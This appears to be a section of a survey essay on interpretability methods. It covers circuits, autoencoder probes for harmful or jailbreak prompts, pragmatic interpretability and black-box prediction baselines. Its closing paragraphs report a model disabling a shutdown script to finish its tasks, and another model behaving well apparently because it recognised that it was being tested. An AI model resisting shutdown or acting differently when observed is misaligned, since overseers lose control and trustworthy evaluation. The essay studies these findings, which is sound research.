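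A researcher could avoid these failures by including every version in the search, but that might not improve the explanation. Rai, Geva and Yao showed this by mixing addition problems with the questions about boxes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.12 on addition, so the tasks seem to use different mechanisms. Yet a single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks, and 98 per cent of its connections were in at least one of those circuits. Adding more kinds of prompt to the search can therefore help a circuit pass more tests, much as adding rows to a table of answers lets it cover more questions.

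Some circuits still work when the sentences are reworded. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tests a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. On the original sentences, the circuit was sufficient to control agreement 83 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered the sentence pattern in six ways, the figure stayed between 81 and 88 per cent for all except the pattern that added an adverb before the verb. Activations from most sentence patterns also worked when swapped into the simplest pattern, but those from the simplest pattern didn't work well in the others.

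*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that rewording the instruction given to language models that rate text changed their circuits about as much as drawing a new sample of prompts did. In one comparison, circuits from the original and reworded instructions overlapped by 74.9 per cent, while circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65 to 70 per cent. Overlap is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because two circuits can share most of their connections and still differ in one that matters.

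These results conflict less than they seem to. Rewording a request for a rating from 1 to 5 barely changes the task, while asking about the eighth item instead of the first might require a different way of finding it. But Wu and colleagues found almost entirely separate circuits for two groups of sentences that look like the same grammar exercise. So we can't always tell from reading two prompts whether one circuit will cover both.

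### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Sparse autoencoders have also had trouble with unfamiliar inputs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful requests to the company's Gemma 2 9B model. They expected a probe limited to a few autoencoder features to work well on new data, because it would have to rely on the main concepts involved. They thought an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activations, would be more likely to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

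They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some of the test prompts contained new jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying, and others only looked harmful. The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the test prompts. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature did worse. Probes that used five or more were close to perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy on the new data than the linear probe, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

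The autoencoders revealed that some harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which probably made the linear probe look better, since it might otherwise have relied on them.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found no consistent benefit from adding autoencoder probes to a collection of simpler methods, although the probes sometimes did better on individual data sets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the same project, reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

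The researcher Sam Marks objected that the DeepMind experiment didn't test whether autoencoders divide activations into the right parts. Even a perfect division, he argued, might not make a probe limited to a few of those parts work better on new data. This is a fair objection. The experiment also tested whether probes could predict human labels, rather than the model's behaviour. A harmful prompt kept that label even if a jailbreak worked and the model complied, and the model might not have a box for harmful intent as people define it. One reader of DeepMind's report suggested that it would be more damaging if autoencoder features couldn't predict whether the model would refuse.

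### Pragmatic interpretability

Smith and colleagues responded to these and other negative results by giving fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind interpretability team went further and announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks that researchers can try on today's models. It would start with the simplest method that might work, even if that method ignored the network's activations.

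The team thought it would have learned more from testing autoencoders on proxy tasks than from its usual practice of measuring how accurately they reproduce activations with a given number of features. A better score on that measure didn't show what anyone could do with the features. The team still recommends autoencoders for discovering things nobody was looking for, but prefers to build a suitable data set when researchers already know what they want to study.

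*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows a project about understanding to use any falsifiable prediction of its hypothesis as a proxy task, even one with no practical use. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues that claims about a network's insides must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The objection that a box diagram could fit anything would not apply to one that met these conditions.

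*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argues that this approach rewards better scores rather than understanding, because it judges interpretability against black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs. The danger is real, since a linear probe can detect harmful requests without revealing how the model recognises them. But if a diagram makes no successful predictions of any kind, we can't tell whether it has given us understanding or only the feeling of it.

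### Scoring written descriptions

A written description of a single neuron or feature can also be tested on new inputs. A feature described as responding to legal language should be active on a contract and inactive on a recipe. Researchers usually score a description by how well a language model can use it to predict the feature's activations on passages that the description's writer hasn't seen.

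A description can score well on such a test even if most of the passages it picks out in ordinary text don't activate the feature. Suppose it correctly classifies 95 per cent of the passages that activate the feature and 95 per cent of those that don't. On a test where half the passages activate the feature, it scores 95 per cent. But if only one passage in a thousand activates the feature in ordinary text, 100,000 passages will include 100 that do. The description will pick out 95 of those and 4,995 others, so fewer than 2 per cent of the passages it picks out will activate the feature.

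Averaging over features can also hide problems, because a feature that is active on every page counts the same as one that is active once in a book. Smith and colleagues therefore gave more weight to features that were active more often. They also tried changing how autoencoders were trained, to discourage features from being active very often. A reader pointed out that this change might split real but complicated features into simpler pieces, which would improve the description scores but make the features less true to the model. A team member agreed that this was plausible. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether someone has found the network's own parts or replaced them with parts that are easier to describe.

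These scores also measure only how well a description predicts a neuron's activation, not its effect on the output. The automated description of the "John" neuron, for example, didn't mention the name that the neuron adds to the output. To test whether descriptions help us predict the network's behaviour, we have to use them to predict its answers.

### Can a black-box predictor do as well?

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on 720 small language models. They trained each one to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the fields. Another language model then saw ten of each model's decisions and had to work out the rule and predict the other 90. In some versions it also received the output of an interpretability method.

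Zhong and colleagues worried that an interpretability method might seem useful only because nobody had asked the model to explain its decisions. So they trained some models to explain their decisions accurately, some to give misleading explanations, and some to give none. The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly, with margins of error of about 2 percentage points.

| Information used | No explanation | Accurate explanation | Misleading explanation |
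|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Also the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Also relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Also autoencoder features with descriptions | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Also a traced circuit | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves accurately, asking them worked at least as well as examining their internals. When they didn't, relevance patching, which estimates how much each field contributed to a decision, improved the predictions by about 4 points. But relevance patching doesn't divide the network into boxes. The methods that do, features and circuits, gave no reliable benefit.

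Even the advantage of relevance patching shrinks against a better black-box method. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that checks many possible rules of the right form against the ten decisions and takes a vote among those that fit. It scored 77.1 per cent when there was no explanation and 78.5 per cent when the explanation was misleading. In the second case it nearly matched relevance patching, though it had the advantage of being given the form of the rules. Relevance patching was more clearly useful for identifying which fields mattered. When there was no explanation, it raised a combined measure of how many right fields and how few wrong ones the guessed rule contained, from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent.

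They also proved a limit on how much any look inside can help:

improvement in accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2).

Here *I* measures how much the internal evidence adds to what we can already learn about the model's next answer from the question, the earlier answers and the model's explanation. If *I* is 0.02, in the natural-logarithm units the formula uses, the best possible improvement is √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If *I* is zero, looking inside the model can't help.

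These models had 2 billion weights and followed artificial rules, so the results may not apply to larger ones. Zhong and colleagues point out that the setting should have been favourable, since the rules were simple and the input stated every relevant field. The results support the objection that a black-box predictor may do as well as a box diagram. The ability scales that Zhou and colleagues fitted to test scores are also black-box predictors, since they predict a model's success on new questions without identifying any part of the model.

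### Prediction without explanation

One reply is that an account of a network's insides should predict both the network's answers and what happens when someone changes an activation, which a black-box predictor can't predict. But Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that success on one kind of prediction doesn't guarantee success on the other.

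In one study, researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. One possible rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as (). A second rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened, so it rejects ))((. The training data contained no strings like ))((, so either rule would sort all of it correctly. All the networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on the kinds of strings they were trained on.

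On new strings that the two rules treat differently, some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few followed neither and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. On familiar strings, that shortcut would have accepted about half of the strings that should be rejected, so the networks can't have been relying on it there. A researcher who fitted boxes to the networks' answers on familiar strings would have had no reason to include the shortcut.

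Li and colleagues then looked inside the networks while they processed familiar strings. Some attention heads distinguished positions where too many brackets had closed from other positions. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. Inspecting the heads therefore had an advantage over black-box prediction, because the networks gave almost identical answers to familiar strings, and those answers couldn't have been used to predict which rule each network would follow.

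These heads may detect bad nesting, which the network then uses to reject the string. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head spread its attention evenly. In networks whose heads always attended most to the badly nested positions, this made the network worse at following the nesting rule, as expected. But a more common kind of head switched its attention depending on how the string ended, and networks with these heads got better at following the rule when the pattern was removed. The heads predicted the behaviour even though they worked against it. Similarly, people who inject insulin tend to have higher blood sugar than people who don't, although insulin lowers it.

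Li and colleagues accept this because they aim to predict what networks do. They compare their position to instrumentalism in the philosophy of science, which values theories for their predictions whether or not the things they describe are real. This position is reasonable for someone deciding whether to trust a network on new inputs. But someone who drew a box labelled "rejects badly nested strings" around one of the more common heads would be wrong about what that head does, however well the box predicted the network's answers.

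Huang and colleagues compared how well sets of activations passed swap tests with how well they predicted correct answers. Sets that did better on one generally did better on the other, but some in early layers did very well on swaps and poorly at prediction. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A box can therefore be real but of little use for predicting mistakes that happen elsewhere.

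Changing a model's input can also test an explanation, and doesn't require access to activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers studied only the model's behaviour, including its written reasoning, and came to suspect that it was confused about whether finishing or shutting down had priority. They predicted that clearer instructions, which they had not yet tried, would solve the problem. Once they told the model that shutting down came first, it always complied.

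Some explanations concern a state that instructions can't easily control. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to zero. One explanation was that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. If so, weakening its internal representation of being tested should make the bad behaviour return. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The test scores alone could not have shown whether this prediction about a new intervention would succeed. The result supports the explanation as long as subtracting unrelated directions of the same size doesn't have the same effect.
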